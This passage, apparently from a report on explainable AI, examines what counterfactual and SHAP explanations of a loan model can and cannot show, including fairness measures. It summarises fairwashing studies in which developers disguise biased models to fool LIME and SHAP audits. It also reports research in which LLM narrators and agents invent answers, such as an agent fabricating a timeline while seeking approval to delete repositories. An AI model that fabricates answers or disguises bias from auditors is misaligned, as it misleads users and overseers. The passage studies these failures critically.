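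Günther and colleagues recommend that developers disclose such properties along with the explanation, or explain a whole region around the case instead of a single point. They prove that without such additions, some of the most widely used explanation methods give no substantial information about complex models, which are the ones people most want explained. Their criterion is demanding. An explanation that fails it can still settle a narrow question, such as how many points income took off the score relative to the average, but it does not support general conclusions about how the model behaves.

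### What a counterfactual leaves open

In the loan example, if the counterfactual's 80 thousand is the smallest income that wins approval and the method checked every smaller one, then both model A and model B would refuse the applicant at 60 thousand with the same debt. The counterfactual doesn't give the score at 60 thousand, so the applicant can't tell whether a partial raise would move them closer to the pass mark or further from it.

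The explanation also doesn't cover incomes beyond the one it names. An applicant told to aim for 80 thousand can count on approval at 90 thousand only if the score never falls as income rises. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) list this among the rarely justified assumptions behind such advice. Another is that the lender will still be using the same model when the applicant comes back.

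A counterfactual does not rank features by importance or show whether the ones it names had to change. "With 80 thousand you would have had the loan" can be true even if the lender would also have approved the applicant for clearing their debt instead. In that case, having 80 thousand is sufficient for approval but not necessary. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), nearly all existing counterfactual methods supply sufficient reasons of this kind.

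American credit law requires lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and in practice they give no more than four. The official commentary suggests finding these reasons by checking which factors put the applicant's points furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those at or just above the pass mark. Barocas and colleagues point out that this method identifies what counted most against an applicant, whereas a counterfactual identifies a small change that would have reversed the decision and may leave the applicant unaware of other serious marks against them.

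### The model's output and the effect of a raise

Even a narrator that can run model A on the new input may answer a different question from the one the applicant meant. Model A would output a score of 40 for someone with an income of 60 thousand and high debt. But the applicant may want to know what would happen if they got a raise. If they used the extra money to pay off their debt, they would score 60 and get the loan.

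A counterfactual explanation describes only how the model would respond to a different input. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) compares these explanations to statements about what a person believes and what would change their mind. Such a statement can be made even if the belief is false, and without knowing what causes what in the world. However, the paper suggests calculating a change in income together with a change in career, so that the result describes a realistic situation.

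Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender whose model uses income and length of employment. A refused applicant learns that a higher income would have been enough. If he takes a better-paid job, his length of employment resets to zero, and he may be refused again. If he waits for a raise in his current job, both features improve, and a smaller raise than the explanation named may be enough. The explanation assumes that only his income changes, but his length of employment changes in both cases.

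Research on algorithmic recourse, which studies what people can do to reverse an automated decision, has tried to account for this. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that people can learn from a counterfactual where they need to get to, but not how to get there. They propose looking for the smallest set of actions that would reverse the decision, instead of the nearest approved input. They work out the consequences of each action with a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others, such as how debt responds to income.

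Predicting the effect on one person is harder than predicting the average effect. Suppose that half the people in the applicant's position would clear their debt after a raise to 60 thousand and the other half would not. Under model A, their average score would be 50, the pass mark, but half would score 60 and half 40. A trial that gave raises at random would measure the average but not identify which half the applicant belongs to.

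*Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) argues for this reason that advice on recourse needs counterfactual reasoning in a stricter sense than the one used so far. The quantity to estimate is

P(ŷ_{R=r} | V = v)

We need to know the probability that the model's output would have been ŷ if the person had taken action r, given everything observed about them, v. Knowing the average effect of an action comes closer to this than knowing which features go together, but it is still not enough.

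*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) notes that the exact calculation depends on the true causal model, including its equations, which people seldom have, and that a wrong model can recommend actions that don't work. One of its proposals is to estimate the action's effect on people similar to the applicant, which gives a weaker answer. So "what would happen if I earned more?", taken literally, is a question that needs further data, however many times the loan model is run.

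A chatbot can report every number correctly and still blur the difference between changing a model's prediction and changing a patient's actual risk. *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) describes a chatbot that discusses heart disease predictions from a neural network trained on American health survey records. When a user asks what would happen if a patient drank less alcohol, the chatbot can run the network on the altered record. It then presents the results as advice on lowering the patient's risk, and the guidelines behind it recommend prompting the language model for causal reasoning to justify that advice. In a study with 34 people, 30 completed a task of this kind, and the researchers saw no hallucinated replies.

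The change in the score reflects how alcohol and heart disease go together in the survey, with the other answers held fixed. People may drink less because they are already ill. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend rules that block advice contrary to medical sense, such as telling an overweight young patient to exercise less. These rules would not catch advice that sounds sensible but has no causal evidence behind it.

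### An experiment on predicting other answers

Researchers can also measure whether explanations put into words help anyone predict a model's behaviour. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) made 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same Wikipedia passage, and had three small language models answer them. An attribution method ranked the passage's sentences and words by their influence on a model's answer to the first question. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted the original model's answer to the second question, once from the first question and answer alone and once with an explanation added. The table gives the increase in exactly correct predictions with the explanation, as a range over the three original models.

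| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Fixed template quoting the top-ranked sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Fixed template naming the top-ranked word | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Top-ranked evidence reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The explained model's own step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |

The rewording in the third row is the closest to what a narrator does, but it barely helped. When Llama 3 was the model being explained, the reworded explanations corrected 57 predictions, made 37 wrong and left 1,110 unchanged. A published example suggests why. According to the quoted sentence, the engineer Arthur Woolf invented a way to reduce heat loss in 1804 and patented an engine in 1805. The reworded version keeps only the patent, which was the answer to the first question, so it would not help with a question about 1804.

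The larger gains came partly from information about the passage, not only about the explained model. GPT-5-mini never saw the passage, so a quoted sentence gave it part of the text that the second question was about. A randomly chosen sentence raised correct predictions about Llama 3 by 4.5 points, against 16.9 for the top-ranked one, so the ranking helped. But with DeepSeek-R1 as predictor, the gain from the top-ranked sentence shrank to 3.9. Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning also raised correct predictions about the other two models by 18.2 points on average, so most of its value came from what it revealed about the passage.

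An explanation is more likely to help with a follow-up question in this setting than in the loan example, because two questions about one passage share evidence, and a sentence that answers the first may help answer the second. The SHAP value for an income of 40 thousand has no such link to the score at an income of 60 thousand. The experiment also used language models to make the predictions, and Hong and Roth leave open how closely these match the predictions people would make.

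### A published loan dialogue

*Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its proposal for layered explanations with a conversation, written by GPT-4, about a refused loan. The context lists four SHAP values: −0.35 for a credit score of 580, −0.25 for an annual income of $28,000, −0.15 for a debt of $10,000 and +0.10 for length of employment. After a summary of these figures, the user asks, "What if I had a higher income?"

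The system replies that the SHAP value for income would probably be less negative or even positive. It adds that at around $50,000 the contribution might shift to about zero or above, which would make the model less confident in refusing, though the outcome would still depend on the other factors. It then offers to run a simulation for a specific income.

There is no sign that anyone computed this reply. The researchers report prompting GPT-4 with the context and the user's questions, and they describe no trained loan model or function that GPT-4 could have called. The $50,000 figure is invented. If the model were linear in income, the contribution would reach zero at the average income in the background data, but the context doesn't give that average. In a model shaped like B, the contribution could become more negative before it improved.

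The words "likely" and "might" soften the claim but don't make clear that it has no source. The warning about other factors is sound, but the offer of a simulation could lead a user to think the system had already consulted the loan model, or at least could.

In the second dialogue in the same paper, the applicant has the same credit score and income, but the model being explained is a small decision tree, and the context states its rules. The tree refuses anyone with a credit score below 600, whatever their income. GPT-4 correctly tells this applicant to raise the credit score first. If the applicant had asked about a higher income instead, the rules would have shown that the tree still refuses the loan at an income of $50,000 and a credit score of 580.

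## Whether the model is fair

Running the loan model on a new input answers many what-if questions, but it doesn't show whether the model is fair to women, because that question is about all applicants.

Researchers have several formal measures of fairness between groups. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, define four of them. Write Ŷ = 1 for an approval, Y = 1 for a person who repays, and G for the group. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires equal approval rates:

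P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1)

Equal opportunity requires the model to approve the same share of each group among people who repay (Y = 1), and predictive equality requires this among people who don't (Y = 0). A model that meets both conditions has equal error rates across groups, which researchers call equalized odds. Calibration, another common measure, requires that among people with the same score, the same share repay in each group.

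Suppose that 160 people, half of them women, apply to the lender, with 20 applicants for each of the eight combinations of income and debt. Model A gives three combinations at least 50 points, so the lender approves 60 people. In a balanced pool, every combination has ten men and ten women, so the lender approves 30 of each. In a skewed pool, men make up 15 of the 20 applicants in each approved combination and 7 of the 20 in each refused one, so the lender approves 45 men and 15 women. Suppose also that, for both men and women, 80% of those in the approved combinations repay and 40% of those in the refused ones would have repaid.

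| Share of the group | Balanced pool, men and women alike | Skewed pool, men | Skewed pool, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30 of 80 (38%) | 45 of 80 (56%) | 15 of 80 (19%) |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 24 of 44 (55%) | 36 of 50 (72%) | 12 of 38 (32%) |
| Approved, among those who would not | 6 of 36 (17%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 3 of 42 (7%) |
| Repaying, among those approved | 24 of 30 (80%) | 36 of 45 (80%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |

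Model A passes every measure in the balanced pool but only calibration in the skewed one. Each of the 160 people has the same score and the same SHAP values in both pools, because sex is not an input and the background data contain the same mix of incomes and debts. For example, the applicant on 40 thousand with high debt gets −10 and −10 in both. Nobody could tell from all 160 attributions which pool they came from. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explainability for fair machine learning* that group measures are statistics over each group, while the Shapley values for one case explain only that prediction.

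Computing any row of the table requires a record of each applicant's sex, and computing the last three also requires knowing who repaid. A real lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can compute the two middle rows only by making assumptions about those people.

### Why the measures conflict

Let T be the share of good payers that the lender approves and F the share of bad payers that it approves. Then, in any group,

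odds of repayment among the approved = odds of repayment in the whole group × T / F

For men in the skewed pool, this is 50/30 × 0.72/0.30 = 4, or four repaid loans for every bad one. Women have lower overall odds of repaying, 38/42, but a higher ratio of T to F, and the product is again 4. If the lender made T and F the same for both sexes, the approved men would repay more often than the approved women. The lender can have equal error rates and equal repayment rates among the approved only if the two groups repay equally often overall, or if it never makes a bad loan.

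Equal approval rates also have drawbacks. To approve 30 men and 30 women from the skewed pool, the lender would have to turn down 15 men who qualify and accept 15 women who don't. Only 18 of the approved women would repay, compared with 24 of the approved men. The lender would also have to look at the applicants' sex. Begley and colleagues conclude that choosing a measure takes extensive knowledge of the context, which a list of SHAP values doesn't supply.

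### When the protected attribute has no weight

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that decisions should not discriminate by. People often take a zero attribution for such an attribute as proof that a model doesn't discriminate. This follows only if a zero attribution means the model ignores the attribute, and if ignoring the attribute prevents the model from discriminating by it.

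The first premise can fail by coincidence. If a lender gives different points to different age bands, an applicant whose band gets exactly the average number of points has a SHAP value of zero for age, even though the model gives some other bands fewer points. The premise can also fail because somebody has manipulated the model, as the experiments below show.

The second premise fails because of proxies, which are features that carry information about the protected attribute. In the skewed pool, income is a proxy for sex, since 30 of the 40 people on 80 thousand are men and 26 of the 40 on 20 thousand are women. Begley and colleagues showed the same effect with a model that predicts from American census data whether someone earns over $50,000. They retrained it with a penalty on the influence of sex until its output no longer depended on sex. The attribution for sex correctly fell to zero,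 but the original and retrained models made the same prediction for more than 98% of test cases. The gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions fell only from 0.193 to 0.184 because the retrained model relied more on marital status and family relationship.

It is harder to decide whether a proxy makes a model unfair. One defence of model A is that men and women with the same income and debt get the same decision, and that men and women with the same score repay equally often. Conditional demographic parity similarly compares approval rates only among people who match on certain features, called resolving variables, that someone has judged acceptable grounds for a decision. The approval gap in the skewed pool is zero if income and debt are both resolving variables, and 37.5 percentage points if neither is.

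An objector can reply that the women may earn less because employers underpaid them, and that the lender then extends this injustice to credit. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) cites a similar argument, that calling a model fair because it ignores an attribute assumes that differences between groups come from personal choices. The two sides disagree about which features are acceptable, and either would need evidence from outside the attribution to support its view, such as repayment rates or the history of women's pay.

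Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles that link explanations to fairness and found that some treat a low weight on a sensitive feature as a guarantee of demographic parity. A low weight does not guarantee parity, because other features can act as proxies for the sensitive one, and parity does not require a low weight either. For example, the lender that approves 30 men and 30 women from the skewed pool achieves parity by giving weight to sex.

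### Experiments in which explanations hid bias

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminate as strongly as possible and tried to make the models' explanations look harmless. They used records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The models predicted reoffending or crime from race alone, and credit risk from gender alone.

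LIME and SHAP both run the model on altered copies of a case, many of which don't resemble real people, and the attack exploits this. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise the copies and put it in front of the biased model. The resulting system based its decisions about real people on race or gender, but used a harmless feature for the copies. For two of the datasets, this was a made-up feature unrelated to race.

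When the decoy used one harmless feature, LIME ranked that feature above race for every held-out defendant and community, and above gender for 91% of the loan applicants. SHAP ranked it first for all the communities, 84% of the defendants and 85% of the loan applicants. SHAP was harder to fool when the decoy used two harmless features. The attack then removed race from first place for only 67% of defendants and 71% of communities. SHAP values have to add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, so SHAP tends to spread credit over several features when no single one stands out.

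Hiding the bias from SHAP also changed some of the decisions. The disguised models agreed with the original biased ones on 91% of defendants, 80% of loan applicants and 75% of communities, while the versions aimed at LIME agreed on 100% in all three datasets. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) replicated the experiment on defendants and found combinations of the two methods that detect hidden bias substantially better. The attack needs a dishonest developer, so we can't infer much from it about how often explanations hide bias by accident. But an innocent-looking attribution can't clear a developer who had a motive to disguise the model.

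Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how such explanations affect readers' trust in a model. They asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model for bail decisions should and should not use. The students most wanted it to leave out race and gender and to include earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, and three simplified sets of rules to explain it. Each explanation matched between 97.3% and 98.9% of the model's decisions. The researchers showed 41 of the students either the model or one explanation and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

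| What the student saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself, which uses race and gender | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted features | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four features | 70% |
| Explanation with the two wanted features only | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, but the differences are large. They appeared even though the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The misleading rules could match the model so closely because other features stood in for race and gender. If a harmless feature always has the same value as the forbidden one, an explanation that names only the harmless feature matches the model perfectly.

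The remaining six students could ask for explanations broken down by race or gender, and only one of them trusted the model. Six students are too few to measure the benefit, but the result suggests that being able to ask the right question of the model matters more than a high rate of agreement.

The term "fairwashing" for this kind of deception comes from Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*. Their program, LaundryML, searches for short lists of rules that imitate an unfair model while looking fairer. It looks for the lowest value of

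(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

where unfairness is the gap in approval rates, and β and λ set how much fairness and brevity count. On census data, the unfair model had a gap of 0.13 between men and women. The chosen rules had a gap of 0.058 and matched 90.8% of the model's decisions. On data about reoffending, the gap between racial groups fell from 0.17 to 0.080, with 74.8% agreement.

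The loan example shows why a stand-in that agrees with the lender on about 90% of decisions can still have a very different gap between men's and women's approval rates. A stand-in that matches 144 of the 160 decisions in the skewed pool differs on 16. If it refuses eight men whom the lender approved and approves eight women whom the lender refused, it approves 37 men and 23 women, and its gap is 17.5 percentage points instead of the lender's 37.5.

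LaundryML can also produce a separate explanation for each person who complains. The researchers tried this on 2,634 women in the census data whom the model had rejected and whose neighbours in the data showed a gap of more than 0.05. For each woman, LaundryML found a set of rules that also rejected her but had no measurable gap among those neighbours, so she would find nothing to contest in the explanation.

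In the 2021 study, Aïvodji and colleagues repeated the exercise on four datasets with several types of model. Fairwashed explanations that were less than half as unfair as the model still matched more than 81% of its decisions on the reoffending data and at least 90% on the other three. They also matched decisions about as well for people they weren't designed for, and for other models. So a regulator can't expect to catch fairwashing by checking whether an explanation disagrees with the model more often on new cases.

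### When the protected attribute has weight

Suppose the applicant's explanation includes a SHAP value of −8 for sex. The natural conclusion, that the model is unfair, also rests on two premises.

A non-zero SHAP value means the model uses the attribute if SHAP draws missing features from all the background data. If it draws them from similar people, it can also credit a feature that the model ignores, as it did with income. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) accepts that explanations can in principle help uncover direct discrimination, in which a model uses such an attribute. But it argues that they cannot address many other aspects of fairness, such as how an organisation frames the problem and where it gets its data.

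The other premise, that using the attribute is unfair, may not hold. Deck and colleagues give the example of university admission tests. Some applicants can pay for preparation and another attempt, so the same test score may predict different results at university for different groups. A model that knows the group can correct for this, and one that doesn't may underrate the poorer applicants. Rules against explicit use of the attribute may still forbid the correction, so a non-zero value remains a good reason to examine the model. But the value doesn't show whether the model leaves the people it affects better or worse off.

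### When two people get the same reasons

Two explanations can have the same wording even when the contributions behind them differ. A narrator could tell two people that "your income and your debt counted against you" when income contributed −20 for one and −10 for the other. If the two are a couple who applied separately, they may conclude from the matching explanations that the lender treated them alike.

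Identical scores and SHAP values don't show that two applicants are treated fairly either. The lender could use model A but set the pass mark at 50 for men and 60 for women. A man and a woman who both earn 80 thousand and have high debt would each score 50, with SHAP values of +20 for income and −10 for debt, but only the man would get the loan. The attribution explains the score, and the discrimination happens afterwards, when the lender compares the score with a pass mark.

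Counterfactual explanations can hide bias in a similar way. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group without justification. The bank could tell a refused applicant that they would have got the loan with double the income, without mentioning that they would also have got it if they belonged to the favoured group. An applicant from the favoured group who was refused only for low income might get the same explanation.

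Even when the lender treats two people alike, they learn only about individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar decisions. In the skewed pool, any man and woman with the same income and debt get the same score, reasons and decision, yet the lender approves three times as many men as women.

### Dividing a gap between groups among the features

Shapley values can give information about groups if someone supplies the group labels. Begley and colleagues use them to divide up the difference in approval rates between two groups, rather than one applicant's distance from the baseline.

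In the skewed pool, the gap to divide is 45/80 − 15/80, or 30/80. The method fills in the features one at a time, as before, but for all the men and all the women. With only their incomes filled in and debt varying as it does in the whole pool, the expected approvals are 41 of 80 men and 19 of 80 women, a gap of 22/80. With only debt filled in, they are 31 and 29, a gap of 2/80. Averaging over the two orders gives

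income: ½ × [22/80 + (30/80 − 2/80)] = 25/80

debt: ½ × [2/80 + (30/80 − 22/80)] = 5/80

Income therefore accounts for 31.25 of the 37.5 percentage points and debt for 6.25. In the balanced pool, both values would be zero. We can tell the two pools apart from these numbers, but not from the applicants' own SHAP values.

Because the values must add up to the gap, a developer can move them from sex to its proxies but can't make the total smaller without making approval rates more equal. In the retrained census model, for example, the value for sex went to zero but the total stayed at 0.184. Begley and colleagues extend the method to equalized odds, which also requires data on outcomes. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) adds statistical tests that help show whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. On the census data, its method identifies age, working hours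 and marital status as sources of unfairness between men and women.

The division doesn't show why women in the skewed pool earn less or whether income is an acceptable ground for refusing them. Nor does it replace a count of approvals, which is enough to establish the gap. Deck and colleagues note that some researchers think fairness audits don't need explanation methods at all. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that explanations made without access to a model's internals can't reliably certify its fairness. This limit applies to the explanations and not to the audit, because an auditor who has the decisions and the group labels can measure the approval gap without that access.

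### What an adequate answer contains

To answer whether the model is fair to women, a narrator would need figures for the whole pool in its prompt, or a function that computes them. In the skewed pool, a good reply might be: "The model does not use your sex. Of the latest 160 applicants, the lender approved 45 of 80 men and 15 of 80 women. Men and women with the same income and debt got the same decision, and most of the gap comes from differences in income. Of those who got loans, 80% of the men and 80% of the women repaid, though only 15 women got loans. The lender does not know how many of the people it refused would have repaid."

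The reply gives the counts behind a measure, so the applicant can see that one more default among the 15 women would lower their repayment rate from 80% to 73%. It also covers more than one measure. The equal repayment rates are the only measure in the table that favours the lender, so a lender that quoted them alone would be selective. A critic who quoted only the approval rates would leave out the lender's strongest defence.

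The applicant may then ask whether it is right to refuse women more often because they earn less, which is a value judgement. The reply can explain the disagreement over whether income should be a ground for refusal, name the person at the lender who decided to use it, and describe how to appeal. If the lender doesn't record applicants' sex, the reply can still state that the model doesn't use sex, as long as it adds that income and debt may act as proxies and that nobody has measured the gap in refusal rates between men and women.

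## How invented answers arise and who believes them

A narrator can write a fluent reply to an out-of-scope question because a language model needs only some text to continue.

### How the reply takes shape

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the program running it picks one of the more likely ones. The probabilities depend on the prompt and on patterns from training, and the finished sentence doesn't show whether a given word came from the prompt or from training.

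Suppose the applicant who earns 40 thousand asks whether a raise to 60 thousand would help. The prompt gives the names "income" and "debt", the applicant's values, the score of 20, the pass mark of 50 and the two SHAP values of −10. This information does not determine the score at 60 thousand. But the training text contained many sentences about loans, and in most of them a higher income helps the borrower, so the most likely reply is some version of "yes, a raise would improve your score". The reply may well also state how many points the raise would add, since the prompt contains several point values.

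The narrator's answer depends more on the feature names than on the SHAP values. If the developers renamed income and debt F1 and F2, the SHAP values would contain as much information about the lender's model as before, but the narrator would have little basis for answering "would a higher F1 help?" because that question has no usual answer. Anything missing from the reply after the renaming came from the narrator's training.

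After a model has learned to continue text, developers train it further on sample answers to instructions, on people's preferences between answers, and sometimes on tasks where a program can check the result. This training shapes the form of its replies. If nearly all the examples pair a question with a direct answer, the model learns to give direct answers.

The evidence on this last step is mixed. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared successive versions of Tülu 3, a series of openly released models that differ in how much of the later training they have had. Overall, this training made the models better at declining to answer unanswerable questions. It did not help when a question left out details needed for the answer, such as a question about how much medicine to give a dog that states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The stage that rewards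 verifiably correct answers made the models worse at declining. In that stage, a model earns no reward for saying "the information isn't there" unless the training set includes questions for which that is the right answer.

Like the question about the dog, an out-of-scope question about an explanation could be settled with information that the prompt doesn't contain. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) warn in *MIRAGE-Bench* that further training can even make such failures worse, by encouraging a model to rely on prior knowledge over the context it is given.

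### Misread numbers, marked guesses and agreement

Several kinds of reply can look like an invented answer. The table shows four that the same refused applicant might receive.

| Reply | What it is | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "Your income took off 20 points." | Misread number | Compare it with the −10 in the prompt |
| "At 60 thousand, your score would be about 45." | Invented answer | Look for a source in the prompt or a computation, and find none |
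| "The explanation doesn't give the score at 60 thousand. A higher income helps with most lenders, but this one may differ." | Guess marked as a guess | Check the claim about lenders in general |
| "Yes, renting will have counted against you." (The applicant had suggested this.) | Agreement with the user's assumption | Ask again with the opposite assumption |

Some invented answers simply agree with what the user's question suggests. An applicant who asks "so a raise would fix this?" may get a yes, and one who asks "a raise wouldn't change anything, would it?" may get a no. The lender's model is the same in both conversations, so at least one of the replies is false. Users can check for this without access to the model by asking the question both ways.

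A guess needs more than a word such as "probably" to mark it, because that word tells the reader how confident to be but not why. The third reply in the table says that its guess is based on lenders in general and that the explanation doesn't cover this lender.

The difference between a misread number and an invented answer is not always clear. In the flipped SHAP charts that Feustel and colleagues used, a positive bar meant a push towards the good outcome. The prompt explained this, but the language model sometimes fell back on the usual convention, for example by treating blue bars as negative. These errors are misread numbers, since the prompt gave the right direction, but they arose in the same way as invented answers, because a familiar pattern from training overrode the particular case.

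MIRAGE-Bench tests language models on tasks in websites and office software, and draws a similar distinction between wrong actions and hallucinated ones. An agent that opens the wrong page because it doesn't know the software has made an ordinary mistake, while one that clicks a button that isn't there has acted on fabricated information. Zhang and colleagues treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones. That definition would be too narrow for narrators, because an invented answer about a raise can turn out to be true.

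### The same-answer test

A simple test for a reply about the explained model is whether the narrator would have written the same thing if a different model had produced the same explanation. Two lenders could use models A and B, which give this applicant identical explanations but opposite answers on a raise to 60 thousand. The narrator would receive identical prompts, so its replies would be the same apart from chance variation in the wording. The reply therefore contains no information about which model the lender uses.

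Bayes' rule gives the same result. For a reader weighing up A against B,

odds of A after the reply = odds of A before the reply × P(reply | explanation, A) / P(reply | explanation, B)

where the odds before the reply already take the explanation into account. The prompt is the same under A and B, so the two probabilities are equal and the fraction is 1. A reader who thought it four times as likely that the lender used A as B should still think so afterwards. If the narrator had run the lender's model at an income of 60 thousand, it would have reported 40 points under A and 15 under B. The fraction would then be very large or close to zero, and the reply would settle the matter.

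The test applies only to claims about the explained model. A general statement such as "SHAP values add up to the difference from the baseline" should stay the same whichever model the lender uses. A reply can also depend on the explanation and still be false. For example, a narrator that doubles every SHAP value would give different replies for different explanations, and all of them would be wrong.

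### Invented answers that turn out to be right

Invented answers are often right. Lenders fit their models to records of real borrowers, and people with higher incomes do tend to repay more often, so the answer that a higher income would help is usually correct. Suppose that nine in ten of the models that could have produced the applicant's explanation give a higher score at an income of 60 thousand. If 1,000 applicants ask about a raise to that income and the narrator always answers that it would help, 900 of them get a true answer. Many people would be right less often if they tried to work it out themselves.

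The 900 correct answers are based on what lenders usually do, so they would have been correct without any explanation. The other 100 applicants have a lender whose model behaves unusually, and finding unusual behaviour is one of the main reasons to explain a model. In the pneumonia example, someone relying on common knowledge would correctly say that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but would wrongly assume that the model predicts a higher risk for patients with asthma.

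The objection also applies only to questions that have a customary answer. Common knowledge may give the direction of an effect, but not the score at 60 thousand or which of two features matters more to a particular lender. A narrator that gets the direction right can easily invent the size of the effect.

But a narrator can share general knowledge while admitting that the explanation doesn't answer the question. "Most lenders reward a higher income, but this explanation doesn't show whether yours does" is as useful to the 900 as the flat yes, and it doesn't mislead the 100. The objection is a good reason to let narrators share what they know about lending, but not to let them present it as a finding about the lender's model.

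### How often language models answer the unanswerable

AbstentionBench tests 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions. Kirichenko and colleagues started from 82 existing datasets and kept 17 in which the right response to at least some questions is to abstain. They made three more datasets by copying mathematics and science problems and deleting everything before the final question. These altered problems are close to a narrator's situation, because the question is still clear but the facts needed to answer it are missing.

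The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines to answer. Recall ranged from almost perfect, on a set of questions with no known answer, to almost zero on a medical dataset. Average recall barely changed across Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. When models did decline, they were generally right to, so excessive caution was not the main problem.

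Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined to answer 24% less often on average than the versions without it. They often made up the missing facts, and gave definite final answers even after reasoning that expressed doubt. Allowing them longer reasoning made them substantially more accurate on ordinary problems but generally less likely to decline.

The benchmark may even overstate how well the models would do as narrators. A second language model judged whether each reply held back, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. It counted caveats and expressions of uncertainty as holding back, so a reply that invents a figure and adds that results may vary could pass.

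MIRAGE-Bench covers the out-of-scope case more directly, using office work instead of quiz questions. One of its six risk settings consists of queries that fit the conversation but go beyond the agent's task. In one example, an agent must get a colleague's approval to delete some code repositories. The colleague asks a question that the agent's instructions and records don't cover, and the agent makes up an answer, "1-2 weeks". To test such moments repeatedly, the researchers freeze the situation just before the risky step, have each model produce the next action, and use another language model to judge whether the action is faithful to the context. They report that the best models of the time still produced hallucinated actions, and that the gap between open and proprietary models was smaller than expected.

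Neither benchmark gives a rate for narrators in 2026. The models in AbstentionBench include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which their developers have since replaced several times. Newer models may handle the contents of a prompt well. Van den Bulck and colleagues, for example, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom reversed a feature's sign. But a reversed sign contradicts information in the prompt, and a model can get better at reading the prompt without getting better at noticing what the prompt lacks. In AbstentionBench, the reasoning models' accuracy rose while their recall fell.

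Even a low rate of invented answers would matter, because out-of-scope questions are common. In the 2026 credit trial mentioned earlier, 77.5% of queries were out of scope. If a narrator invented answers to only one in twenty of those, about four in every hundred queries would get an invented answer, and nothing in the wording would distinguish it from the others.

### What experts and lay people noticed

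Feustel and colleagues had people rate such replies. They took 20 questions that users had asked their dialogue system, five on each type of explanation, and compared the system's template reply to each with a new one from a GPT model (the paper names both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o). The prompt contained the case, the explanation, the preceding conversation and the question, and told the model to use only this information and invent nothing.

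The table gives the average ratings for factual correctness from the nine experts and eleven lay people, on a scale from one to five.

| Replies about | Experts, template | Experts, GPT | Lay people, template | Lay people, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
| Similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| Domain knowledge | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |
| SHAP values | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |
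| All 20 questions | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

The experts rated GPT's replies as less correct overall than the templates, and the difference is statistically significant. The lay people rated GPT's replies slightly higher, but the 0.2-point gap could easily be chance (p = 0.42). The ratings therefore support the claim that lay people failed to notice a drop in correctness that experts saw, but they don't establish that lay people find GPT's replies more correct than templates. On SHAP values, where the errors were plainest, lay people also rated GPT's replies lower.

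The raters' agreement on factual correctness was close to what chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.018 for the experts and 0.036 for the lay people. Even these figures overstate agreement, because the researchers computed them from the three raters in each group who agreed most. The experts agreed most on the SHAP replies (0.295), which either got the direction of a bar right or didn't. On the other replies, raters could not agree on which were accurate, even though they had the explanation and guidelines with worked examples. An applicant reading alone, with no instruction to look for errors, is unlikely to do better.

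The differences were much clearer on other qualities. Both groups found the GPT replies more coherent, plausible and useful. The experts' average usefulness rating rose from 2.94 with templates to 4.19 with GPT, and the lay people's rose from 2.49 to 3.94. Most participants preferred the GPT replies overall, and lay people did so even for SHAP values, where they had rated the GPT replies less correct. The researchers acknowledge that some of this preference may reflect how stiff the templates were.

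People can also come to trust explanations more after talking to a model that makes factual errors. Zhang and colleagues compared EMCEE with LLaVa-1.5, the model they had started from. Annotators judged only 70% to 77% of a sample of LLaVa-1.5's answers factually correct, yet among the 20 people who talked to it, average trust in the explanations rose from 4.1 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale. It stayed at about 4.1 among people who spent the same time reading the explanations on their own, and rose from 4.1 to 5.0 among those who talked to EMCEE, which made fewer factual errors.

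### Readers who go beyond the explanation unaided

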